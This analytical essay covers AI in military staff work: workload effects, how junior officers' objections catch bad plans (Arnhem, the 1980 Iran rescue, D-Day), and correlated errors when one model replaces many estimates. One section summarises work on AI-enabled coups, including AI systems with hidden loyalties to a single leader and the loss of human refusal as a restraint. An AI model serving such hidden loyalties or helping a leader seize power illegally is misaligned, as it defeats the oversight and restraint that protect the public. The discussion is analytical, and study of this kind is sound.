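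None of the trials measured whether software can keep a running estimate accurate for several days while reports arrive late or contradict each other. None tested whether it can write a full order in which the fuel section agrees with the timeline, or whether it would interrupt a war game to object to a plan. CSET's resupply and air-planning cases are proposals, so they provide no evidence on these questions. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain limited because of military secrecy and commercial confidentiality.

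Armies may therefore have better evidence than they publish. But a company may not know how well its own model performs in military use. An official at Anthropic, whose language model Maven has used, told Defense One that the company had not validated the model for compiling target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using it.

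## Does AI reduce staff work or create more of it?

AI makes some staff products much quicker to write, but the staff does not necessarily have less to do. The American military has announced several large time savings without saying that any headquarters cut a post as a result. In the civilian workplaces that researchers have studied, workers often used the time saved to produce more, do other tasks or have a slightly easier day.

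### Two predictions

One hypothesis is that AI reduces the hours each staff product takes while the number of products stays the same, so a headquarters can remove posts. The other is that commanders and other sections ask for more products once each one takes less time, until the staff work as many hours as before. This is the Jevons effect, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Unlike Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available, the Jevons effect requires demand for the extra products.

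Suppose an intelligence section writes 10 summaries a week at 4 hours each. That takes 40 hours, or one full-time post. If AI cuts the time to 1 hour each and demand stays at 10, the work takes 10 hours, which frees three quarters of a post. If demand rises to 50, the work takes 50 hours, not counting the time needed to check the summaries. The section breaks even at 40 summaries, because the saving disappears whenever demand grows by the same factor as the time per product falls.

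Checking the summaries lowers the break-even point. If each one takes half an hour to check, the old workload was 45 hours a week and the new one is 75. The saving disappears once demand triples to 30 summaries a week. If six people also spend ten minutes each reading every summary, their total reading time rises from 10 hours a week to 50, and the section's own figures probably won't include it.

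Software can be useful even if staff hours rise. A commander who needed 50 summaries and could previously get only 10 is better off with all 50, but still can't cut any officers from the staff.

*How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (Champion, 2025) gives a US Army lieutenant colonel's optimistic case. After 18:00, an officer in the sixth meeting of the day gives the transcript to a language model, which returns a summary, a list of tasks and a slide. The officer makes some spot checks and small edits, then goes home at 18:15. But the article also shows how demand for staff work can grow. An officer with two meetings at the same time used to have to miss one or send a sergeant. Champion's officer records both and has the model summarise them, so neither meeting has to be cancelled. Going home earlier benefits the officer but doesn't free a post. Champion notes that the Army is cutting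 headquarters staff anyway and asking those who remain to do "more with less".

### What the military has measured

The most specific American claims come from officials whose job is to promote the tools.

| Task | Before | After | Who gave the figure | Posts reported removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber task, 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Head of the team that built the agent | None |
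| Spot report, World Cup task force | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Head of the team that built the agent | None |
| Annual report to Congress | 200 hours | 5 hours | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | None |
| "Many tasks" | Months | Days | The Pentagon's AI office | None |

Captain Ryan Hetrick gave the first two figures at an industry conference, according to MeriTalk. His task force exists to speed up AI adoption, according to Collins, so he is not a neutral judge. He did not say how his team measured the times or whether those times include checking.

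A spot report is a short message about something that has just happened. Hetrick's team built the reporting agent for the White House task force on the football World Cup, working with the FBI, the Coast Guard and military personnel. The agent saves 18.5 minutes per report, so an office would have to write about 130 reports a week to save 40 hours. Hetrick said officials used the time to coordinate their response to events, which is a good use of it but means the agent did not shorten their working hours.

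The claim about Congress comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). He gave it as an example of what users tell him, not as a test result. It is still a good candidate for a real saving, because Congress wants only one report a year, however quickly staff can write it. The 195 hours are nearly five working weeks, or about a tenth of a full-time post over a year. Staff would lose most of that saving if they then spent three weeks verifying the figures.

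The number of people using GenAI.mil has grown. Michael counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the platform had more than 1.2 million users by April, and in September a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026).

These totals are weak evidence of how much work the platform does. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. The same month, the Department of War (2026) reported that 1.6 million people had produced "tens of millions" of prompts in the platform's first six months. Even 99 million prompts would be only about 62 per person. Many users had joined recently, but the average still suggests that many used it only occasionally. The department's announcement also includes the claim about months and days, but gives no method or list of tasks.

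A headquarters would need to count its products before and after adopting AI to choose between the two hypotheses. None of these officials gave such a count. The closest military evidence is the staff college exercise in which summaries grew from about three pages to 20. At two minutes a page, each reader would need 40 minutes per summary instead of six.

### Five stages at different speeds

Writing the document is only one part of staff work. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) divides the work of Pentagon staff into five stages: requirement, assignment, analysis, deliverable and implementation. Canter, a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon, illustrates them with an order he once received to merge operational and intelligence reports in a new decision-support tool, a project that went wrong at every stage.

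The *requirement* is the decision that somebody must do the work. In this case, it came in a memo that a department's deputy head signed a few days before leaving office. The memo did not name anyone to contact. Canter would let software start predictable tasks, such as yearly reports, but keep a person responsible for each one.

*Assignment* means deciding who does the work. Several wrong offices each held the memo for days, and Canter received it weeks late. He expects software to assign tasks better than people do, because it can compare a task with organisation charts and regulations.

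He considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. The project had no clear precedent and needed original thought. Like Wilcox and Metcalf, he wants officers to think such a problem through before they use a language model.

The project depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist. Software can save time drafting the *deliverable* (the paper, plan or briefing), but it can't supply the missing infrastructure or money.

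*Implementation* is the follow-up. The project had detailed measures of progress but nobody to oversee them. Canter suggests using AI agents to ask officers for updates and combine the answers into a status report.

His proposals would affect workload in different ways. Sending the memo to the right office would have saved weeks of waiting but probably only a few hours of labour, so it would not free a post. With an agent that requests updates, the final report takes less work to produce, but each request gives someone else a small task. If 40 officers each spend 15 minutes a week answering, that adds ten hours of work a week.

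Canter warns that uneven automation can leave teams that depend on one another working at very different speeds. Suppose a planning team uses AI to send 50 papers a week to a legal office that can clear 15. After four weeks, 140 papers are waiting. The legal office can ask for more lawyers, read less carefully or persuade the planners to send fewer papers. Only the last keeps both the workload and the standard of review where they were.

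Security rules make this problem more likely. Canter expects unclassified work to speed up before classified work, because classified networks are isolated and harder to connect to new tools. Much operational planning is classified. Champion suggests starting a product on an unclassified network, then moving it to a classified one to add the secret data. This avoids the delay but adds a step. He also says that language models are becoming available on classified networks, so the gap may narrow.

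Canter is optimistic about automation overall. He would have specialised agents work on several stages at once, so that one flags an impossible task while another alerts the offices concerned. But he also wants dedicated staff to check AI output and specialists who can explain the tools to everyone else, which would mean new posts. His evidence is his own experience and one failed project, which he thinks automation would have improved in places but not rescued. Cancelling that memo would have taken the least work.

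### Why automation needs more support

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, gives a more general reason to expect extra work. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he distinguishes substitutes from complements. A new baker's cheap bread is a substitute because it replaces more expensive bread. If people then buy more bread, butter and jam become more valuable, which makes them complements.

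Lindsay argues that AI replaces prediction but depends on good data and human judgement. An army that makes more predictions therefore needs more people to obtain data, repair systems, settle disputes between organisations and decide what to do with the results. An enemy adds to this work by corrupting the data or fighting in ways that are new to the software. He concludes that relying on AI even for mundane tasks will make military organisations "more reliant on people, not less".

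The growth of headquarters after the digital programmes of the 1990s fits this argument. But Lindsay published it in 2023, before agents could do much office work, and he does not estimate how many people any headquarters would need. The extra people might also be engineers based at home, so the field staff could shrink while the army's total workforce grew. Lindsay accepts that routine areas such as logistics, administration and personnel are the best candidates for automation, since they have stable rules and plenty of records. An army could therefore cut posts in a personnel office but need more people to support a division's planning tools.

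### More code, about the same amount of software

Programmers have used AI agents more intensively than almost any other office workers, and their systems record what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

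The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the typical request also became longer. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate the gain linked to AI at about 1.5 times. They consider this an upper bound for other companies because this one had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Adopting AI had little measurable effect in its older code.

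Despite the time saved, developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Total output tripled while output per developer doubled, which implies that the number of active developers grew by about half.

Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. Each handled about twice as many requests as before, and the share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. For every 100 requests the company once had, it now had about 310, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Software reviewed most requests, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

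Quality did not collapse, as developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before. Some of the old human review may therefore have added little. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A bad military plan is also harder to undo than a bad code change, for example when a brigade is already halfway across a river.

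This is only a partial test of the Jevons effect, because an executive ordered the extra output rather than customers asking for it. But military staffs also follow orders, and Pentagon leaders are pressing them to use AI.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked how much of the additional code written with AI tools became finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier. With three generations of AI tools, the number of saved code changes rose by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. In four large app stores, the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

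They explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing and launching. Their estimate of how easily AI output can replace that work is 0.25, on a scale where zero means not at all and higher numbers mean more easily. To see what 0.25 means, let *D* be the amount of drafting and *R* the amount of reviewing, each starting at 1, and suppose that both matter equally:

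output = (½*D*⁻³ + ½*R*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If drafting doubles and reviewing does not change, output rises by 21 per cent. If drafting becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are invented, but output has a ceiling under any weights as long as people still have to do part of the job. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, but a commander who can consider only three courses of action still gains little from thirty more.

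### Do people who use AI work fewer hours?

Surveys often report that AI saves time, but they usually ask people to imagine working without it. The US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) relies on a question about how many more hours people would have needed without AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, use a similar question for a quarterly American series. Someone could truthfully report saving two hours and still work as long as before.

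Studies that observe working time find smaller effects. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to records of their hours and pay (Fortune, 2025). AI users saved about 3 per cent of their time, or a little over an hour a week. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* reports no significant change in hours worked or earnings. Humlum asked in Futurism what people do with the time they save: "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?" These results predate the present generation of AI agents, so the savings may now be larger.

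The best evidence that AI lightens workloads comes from a randomised experiment in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave an AI tool for email, meetings and writing to some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks. This counts against an immediate Jevons effect, in which doing work more efficiently increases the demand for it, though six months may be too short for managers to change what they ask for.

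In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), Korean workers reported that AI cut their working time by 3.8 per cent, but those who saved more time produced hardly any more. They mostly used the saved time for leisure during working hours. A tired staff may benefit from that, but a commander looking for posts to cut would have trouble seeing the time saved.

### What checking costs

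A reviewer has to know what the author meant as well as whether the text is correct. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), programmers said this had become harder because authors who used AI sometimes couldn't explain their own intentions. Reviewers also struggled to decide how closely to check work when they didn't know how its author had used AI. One developer could produce five pull requests a day, but lost so much time to feedback and repeated tests that the extra output held them back.

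Respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) mostly reported more requests and a problem with low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. Both studies rely on reviewers' own accounts, which are unlikely to understate their workload. Reviewers in the first study also saw authors repeat the same mistakes less often than before.

Some staff products are much harder to check than others. If an AI agent totals the fuel in a brigade's trucks and links each figure to a stock report, the logistics captain can verify a sample in minutes. If it claims that the enemy will not defend the southern crossing, the intelligence officer may need to repeat most of the analysis to check it. A headquarters that measures drafting time but not checking time would record similar savings for both.

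### When saved hours become fewer posts

The most reliable way to keep the time AI saves is to cap demand. If the commander in the first example still accepts only 10 summaries a week, drafting and checking fall from 45 hours to 15, which frees 30 hours, or three quarters of a post. Some products have a natural cap, because a brigade with one mission needs one main order and Congress wants one annual report. Routine briefings have no such limit, so somebody with authority has to refuse extra ones. A cap should cover length as well as number, or the 10 summaries may grow to 20 pages each.

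A headquarters can also reduce staff work by abolishing products that nobody uses. Cancelling an unused daily briefing that takes five officers an hour each to prepare saves 25 officer-hours in a five-day week and requires no software. Automating the briefing would save less time and give staff a reason to keep it.

Faster checking helps, but it can't make up for unlimited demand. Suppose better links to the original reports cut the checking time from 30 minutes per summary to 5. The section could then write about 41 summaries a week, up from 30, before exceeding its old workload of 45 hours. At 50 summaries, it would still work 54 hours.

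Even a lasting saving may not allow a headquarters to remove a post. In a staff of 100, the Danish saving of about 3 per cent equals three people's work, but it is spread across the staff at about an hour a week each. An intelligence officer can't readily use a spare hour to do a fuel planner's work, so to remove three posts the headquarters would have to move tasks between specialists and train them to do each other's work. Removing a post is easier when one person spends most of the week on a single capped product, such as a report that software can now compile and a colleague can quickly verify.

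## How do junior officers' estimates and objections catch bad plans?

Junior officers catch a bad plan when they know something the planners don't, work out what it means and get someone with authority to listen. Each of these steps can fail. Warnings before the battle of Arnhem in 1944 reached senior commanders but changed too little. When the United States planned its 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, hardly anyone outside the planning team was able to give a warning.

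### A running estimate at work

Under US Army doctrine, staff sections use their running estimates to judge whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the unit can support what it plans to do next. Three majors and an analyst who work with division staffs in training write in Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025) that an estimate should start with facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units and the enemy's activity, and end with conclusions and recommendations, including their risks.

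In the invented river crossing, the logistics captain starts with the fact that the brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel. The captain assumes that the vehicles will burn about 8,300 gallons an hour and that no more fuel will arrive until they reach the hills. The fuel would last 24 hours, so if the operation starts at 06:00 on Wednesday, the brigade runs out at 06:00 on Thursday. The northern plan takes 28 hours and needs about 233,000 gallons, so the leading battalions would stop four hours short of the hills with a river behind them. The captain concludes that the brigade can't support the northern plan and recommends either getting more fuel or choosing the southern plan, which takes 22 hours.

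Many estimates report facts without drawing conclusions from them. The trainers often saw staffs give a commander raw figures, such as fuel stocks or the percentage of vehicles still working, believing this was enough for a decision. They think this happens because junior staff may not know what the operation is for, commanders may not explain what they need to know, and the usual templates put the conclusions last. The trainers would put the conclusions first and keep the working ready for anyone who wants to check it.

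A captain who only reads out "200,000 gallons" adds nothing that an AI agent connected to the stock records couldn't provide. War on the Rocks cites this weakness in arguing that running estimates should be automated first. But the trainers propose better templates and habits rather than fewer people, and an agent that doesn't know the plan would also report only the number.

### Where the objection can get lost

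If nobody has told the captain that the northern plan takes 28 hours, the captain can't compare that time with the 24 hours and may never object.

The captain may also notice the problem and keep quiet. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is small and civilian, so it can't show how often captains stay silent, but captains in a military headquarters have at least as much reason to do so as civilian employees.

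If the captain does speak up, the major who heads the section may turn "the fuel runs out on Thursday morning" into "fuel is tight". The executive officer may then drop the line because the briefing is too long. Either may have a good reason. The major, for example, may know about a fuel convoy that the captain hasn't heard of. Or the commander may hear the warning clearly and accept the risk.

The war game avoids some of these losses because the captain hears "28 hours" at the same time as the planners and can object on the spot, before anyone has edited the objection.

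### What a junior post provides

A junior post can serve four functions: knowing things that nobody else knows, judging independently, having the standing to object, and refusing or reporting an unlawful order. An AI tool can perform some of these functions much better than others.

Information is the easiest to test. Suppose the recorded supply is 200,000 gallons, but a sergeant in the supply battalion has told the captain that 20,000 of them are in tankers awaiting repair. The remaining 180,000 gallons would last 21.6 hours, so even the southern plan would fall 24 minutes short. An AI agent can account for the broken tankers only if somebody has recorded them. But it can search every annex of every order, which no captain has time to read.

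AI can also provide a second opinion. It can recalculate a plan's fuel needs in seconds, and it doesn't risk a promotion by contradicting a colonel. It is less independent if the planners used the same model to draft the plan, because it may repeat its own mistake.

Planners at US Forces Japan used language models to find weaknesses in their own thinking. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, writes that the models produced several accounts of the command's purpose. Each was coherent but failed at some point, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. The planners studied those failures and advised the commander to keep three separate roles instead of forcing them into one.

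People still had to find the faults and decide what they meant. Denzel, a Marine planner there, has also seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision. He argues that because AI makes plausible plans easy to produce, the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now "the willingness to say no". His evidence comes from one unusual headquarters, but it shows that a staff can use the same tool to question a plan or to avoid questioning it.

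Standing is harder to automate. The captain is junior but is responsible for fuel, has a seat at the war game and can expect an answer, whereas anyone can dismiss a warning on a screen. An army could give the software some standing, for example by requiring the commander to sign for the risk before issuing an order with an unresolved fuel shortage. But if the software raised such warnings every hour, commanders would soon sign without reading them. Wilcox and Metcalf add that good staff officers "own" a problem as if its outcome affected them personally, partly because soldiers' lives depend on their work. An officer who feels that way has a reason to raise the problem again after the first refusal.

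### Refusing an unlawful order

Staff officers can refuse to plan an unlawful operation, or report it to a lawyer or an inspector. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing people with AI could remove this restraint on leaders. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed many others to cooperate. Those people can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly, and a leader who expects this may never try. A leader whose AI systems do the same work needs far fewer willing people. Davidson and his colleagues are especially concerned about systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use.

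Subordinates can restrain their leaders by refusing to carry out a plan, as happened in the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters wanted the Russian parliament building stormed, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

The best reply is that developers can also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and his colleagues themselves recommend. People are an unreliable safeguard, since many officers have obeyed criminal orders and leaders can promote those who will obey them. Unlike a captain, a model can also be tested on thousands of unlawful orders before an army uses it.

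However, whoever controls the model can retrain or replace every copy at once, whereas a leader who depends on thirty officers has to win over each of them, and any one may talk. The reply therefore works only if someone other than the leader controls the model and can detect changes to it.

A brigade that cuts 30 planners but keeps its thousands of soldiers loses only a small part of this restraint. The loss would be greater in a national headquarters, where a few officers may be the only people who see an unlawful plan in time to report it. It would also be greater in an army that also automated the units carrying out the orders.

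### Arnhem: a warning that reached the top

In September 1944, the Allies launched Operation Market Garden, in which three airborne divisions were to seize bridges in the Netherlands so that a British army could advance into Germany. It failed at Arnhem, where the Germans effectively destroyed the British 1st Airborne Division.

In the best-known account, Major Brian Urquhart, head of intelligence for the British Airborne Corps, received low-altitude photographs of German tanks near Arnhem. He showed them to his commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, who seemed uninterested. Urquhart soon lost his post, officially on medical grounds.

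Ritchie (2024), in *Arnhem*, disputes much of this story. Searches of the British archives have found no such low-level photographs, and the squadron that supposedly took them flew low only to photograph fixed sites such as bridges. A photograph taken from high altitude on 12 September, found in a Dutch university's collection in 2014, shows tanks in a wood north of Arnhem. They were older models that probably belonged to a training regiment, and they had gone by the time a second aircraft photographed the same spot later that day. Ritchie thinks Urquhart saw enlargements of the first photograph and later misremembered it as a low-level one. Another officer recalled Urquhart showing him pictures of tanks, so there is good reason to believe Urquhart did raise the alarm.

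Urquhart was right to worry, but the tanks in his most famous evidence probably moved south and had no influence on the first day's fighting. Ten days before the landings, Browning himself had warned senior officers of 1st Airborne that a German armoured corps might be refitting near Arnhem. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade had to take the bridge, heard the warning but wrote after the war, "I certainly never considered it in my plan."

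Generals objected too. Decrypted German messages alarmed Lieutenant General Miles Dempsey, who commanded the army meant to reach the paratroopers, and he proposed crossing the Rhine further south. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery kept Arnhem as the objective but agreed to enlarge the airborne force from one division to three. General Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, then proposed sending a second division to Arnhem itself, but Montgomery dismissed the idea. A flatter staff would not have solved this problem, because Montgomery had already heard the warning from officers close to his own rank.

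The layers between headquarters did weaken the warning before it reached the troops. In a summary on 13 September, 1st Airborne's intelligence staff estimated that some 10,000 German troops were north of Arnhem, possibly including the remains of one or two armoured divisions. But a senior airborne intelligence officer had visited the headquarters in Belgium the day before and found much greater optimism there, and the division's next summary was accordingly more optimistic. The airborne staffs in England relied heavily on the headquarters in Belgium for intelligence, so they had little evidence of their own with which to challenge its view.

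Even the pessimists did not foresee how quickly the Germans would assemble a defence from trainees, retreating troops and garrison units. Ritchie thinks this speed probably contributed more than anything else to the German victory.

### The Iran rescue: nobody to object

In April 1980, eight American helicopters set out for a landing site in the Iranian desert on a mission to rescue hostages in Tehran. The plan required six helicopters to continue from there, but only five were fit to fly on, so the commander called off the mission. Eight servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport aircraft during the withdrawal.

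Six senior officers who had played no part in the operation, led by retired Admiral James Holloway, reviewed it afterwards. Their *Rescue Mission Report* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) found that the planners had in effect reviewed their own work. For the sake of secrecy, the organisers decided against asking a few experienced outsiders to criticise the plan, and the Joint Chiefs did without the staff who normally examine plans for them. The Joint Chiefs received three briefings, with no hostile review in between, and as far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody issued a final written plan before the mission.

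An independent reviewer might have questioned the number of helicopters. The planners had raised it from four to eight as the assault force grew, and 18 months of flight records seemed to support their choice. Holloway's group thought that planners free of the secrecy constraints would have wanted at least ten and perhaps twelve. Suppose each helicopter independently had an 80 per cent chance of being fit to continue. The chance of having at least six fit to continue would have been about 80 per cent with eight helicopters and about 99 per cent with eleven. The real gain would have been smaller, because a dust cloud can affect every helicopter at once. More helicopters would also have been easier to detect and used more of the reserve fuel.

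The dust surprised the pilots. The weather team had not forecast a long stretch of poor visibility for that night, but it had listed suspended dust as a possible hazard. A table in the plan's weather annex showed how often it occurred by place and month. However, the team had no direct contact with the crews. An intelligence officer delivered the forecasts, so the pilots couldn't question the forecasters. Holloway's group pointed out that the important uncertainties usually come to light in conversations between forecasters and pilots.

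An AI agent with access to the whole plan could probably have found that table and shown it to the pilots. But the same secrecy rules might have kept the agent from reaching the pilots, and someone would still have had to judge how the dust would affect the mission.

A fuller staff might have caught another problem. One crew abandoned its helicopter after an instrument warned of a possible fault in a rotor blade, the same type of warning that had already ended a training flight. Holloway's group thought an established squadron's staff might have looked into these warnings, so that the crew could have decided with better information whether to fly on.

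At least one outsider had doubts before the mission but did not press them. William Odom, an Army officer on the National Security Council staff, attended a briefing of the Joint Chiefs and wondered how they could know what they claimed to know. He had nevertheless encouraged Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to have confidence in the operation. In *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, Odom accepted some of the blame but noted that he had been excluded from the final meetings.

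Writing with hindsight, Holloway's group agreed that none of its alternatives, or even all of them together, could have guaranteed the mission's success. It also judged that the plan probably had the best chance of any available. Still, without an independent review, the planners missed several opportunities to find problems while they could still fix them.

### D-Day: an objection that was wrong

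Historians look for ignored warnings after a disaster but have less reason to look for them after a success, so a collection of famous failures makes objectors seem more reliable than they are.

Senior officers also object to plans. Air Chief Marshal Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory was Air Commander-in-Chief for the invasion of Normandy (Leigh-Mallory, 1947, *Air Operations by the Allied Expeditionary Air Force in N.W. Europe*). A week before D-Day in June 1944, he urged Eisenhower to cancel the American airborne landings because he expected catastrophic losses.

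According to the Pritzker Military Museum & Library's *Secret Cable from General Eisenhower to General Marshall Reporting on Airborne Success*, casualties in the assault were predicted to reach 70 per cent of the gliders and nearly half of the airborne troops. Glider losses were heavy but lower than predicted, and aircraft losses were also lighter than expected.

Others shared Leigh-Mallory's concern. A participant's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *D-Day* describes widely differing views on how to use the airborne troops and real concern about losses. Eisenhower later wrote that he asked Leigh-Mallory to put his recommendation in a letter, thought it over alone and decided to go ahead. He believed one of the beach landings depended on the airborne troops, so accepting the objection could have endangered the wider invasion.

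Eisenhower considered the objection but overruled it. The outcome doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable, since a risky operation can go well by luck. But a commander who cancelled an operation whenever an expert predicted heavy losses would also make serious mistakes. If an AI agent raised such warnings, someone would need to judge them as Eisenhower did.

### What experiments on dissent have found

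Experiments can compare groups with and without a dissenter, which military history rarely allows. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that no student could tell from their own sheet that this candidate was best. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose correctly. They spent too much of the discussion on what everybody already knew.

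A staff can easily have a hidden profile, in which the facts that would expose a bad plan are split among its members. If the engineer knows the capacity of the bridges and the captain knows about the broken tankers, a plan may look sound until somebody combines the two. Studies have repeatedly found that groups have difficulty pooling such facts. AI could help by collecting each section's facts before the meeting, as long as the sections have written them down.

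Disagreement also helps groups find the right answer. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference rarely solved it. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when every member was wrong at first, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely. An objection can therefore be useful even if the objector's own plan is bad.

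Genuine dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, groups facing a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned devil's advocate, even one who really held the assigned view. Still, Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate generally made better decisions than those that only received an expert's recommendation.

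An AI agent told to attack a plan is more like an assigned devil's advocate than a captain who is worried about the plan, because the staff know it would attack any plan they gave it. Officers may find its criticism easier to dismiss. But all these experiments tested people's reactions to other people, mostly in short tasks without ranks or real danger, so they do not show how a staff would respond to an AI critic that was often right.

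### Bringing the objector closer to the commander

A flatter staff could let through some warnings that layers of review now filter out. In the Iran mission, direct contact between forecasters and pilots would have removed one such layer. If the logistics captain briefs the commander directly, neither the major nor the executive officer can soften the warning about fuel.

The reviewers also remove weak objections. Suppose the staff raise 20 objections, of which four are serious. Each of the two reviewers passes on 90 per cent of the serious ones they receive and half of the rest. On average, the commander then hears about seven objections, of which just over three are serious. Without the reviewers, the commander hears all four serious objections, but hearing all 20 at five minutes each takes 100 minutes instead of about 36.

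The extra hour is clearly worth spending if the fourth objection is as serious as the brigade running out of fuel beyond the river. A brigade could also keep its reviewers for routine comments but let anyone take an objection about a flaw that threatens the whole plan directly to the commander, who would have to answer it in writing. A captain's serious warning would then get through without the commander having to handle every disagreement.

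A direct line to the commander doesn't help if the brigade has abolished the captain's post. The commander would get the fuel figure from the AI agent sooner, but the figure would still be 200,000 gallons unless somebody had recorded the broken tankers.

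## If one model replaces many estimates, are its errors repeated everywhere?

The errors are mostly repeated, because copies of one language model make many of the same mistakes. Models from different companies also share mistakes, though to a lesser extent. If one model replaces the separate estimates of twelve officers, an army loses most of what the twelve gained by checking one another, and every headquarters that uses the model may be wrong at the same time. The army may still benefit if the model is accurate enough, or if the officers were already making the same mistakes.

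### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a plan contains a serious flaw, and each officer who reviews it has a 30 per cent chance of noticing. If two officers review it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²). With five officers, it is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵).

This works only if one officer missing a flaw doesn't make the next officer more likely to miss it. Suppose that half of all flaws involve something that nobody on the staff learned to look for, and that each officer notices 60 per cent of the rest. Each officer still catches 30 per cent of flaws overall. But two officers together catch 42 per cent, five catch just under 50 per cent, and even a hundred would catch no more than 50 per cent. Statisticians call mistakes that tend to occur together correlated errors.

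Independent opinions also improve numerical estimates. If several officers estimate how long a river crossing will take, some will guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in the average. For *n* estimates with no common bias:

variance of the average = *s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*

Here *s*² is the variance of one officer's estimate, meaning its average squared error, and *r* is the correlation between two officers' errors. The variance of the sum of *n* errors is made up of *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*². The variance of the average is therefore *s*²/*n* if *r* is 0, but it stays at *s*² if *r* is 1, however many officers contribute estimates.

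Dividing *n* by the part in square brackets gives the number of independent estimates the group is worth. Twelve officers are worth 3.75 independent estimates if *r* is 0.2, but only 1.2 if *r* is 0.8. However many officers are added, the group can never be worth more than 1/*r* independent estimates, which is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Majority votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that a majority vote among perfectly correlated models is no more accurate than one of them alone.

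The formula also shows how accurate one model must be to beat the twelve officers:

| Correlation between officers' errors | Independent estimates that twelve officers are worth | Model wins if its typical error is below this share of one officer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 90% |

If *r* is 0.2 and one officer's estimate is typically off by four hours, the average of the twelve is typically off by about two. To match that, the model's errors must be about half as large as one officer's. A model with good data on roads, bridges and vehicles might well achieve this for a crossing time, but that would be much harder when estimating whether the enemy will fight for the far bank.

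### When every estimate is wrong in the same direction

The comparison fails if it accounts only for how much the estimates vary, because they may also share an error. Suppose all twelve officers assume that the enemy will not defend the far bank, which makes their estimates six hours too short on average. Averaging the estimates removes the officers' individual differences, but the result is still six hours too short.

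A model can have the same problem and look more reliable. Suppose its answers vary by only one hour when the staff ask repeatedly, but are three hours too short on average. Its typical error is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 hours. The average of twelve officers' estimates has a typical error of 2.1 hours if the officers have no common bias, even though their individual estimates vary far more than the model's answers. An army therefore has to compare the model's answers with what happened in past exercises, not just with each other.

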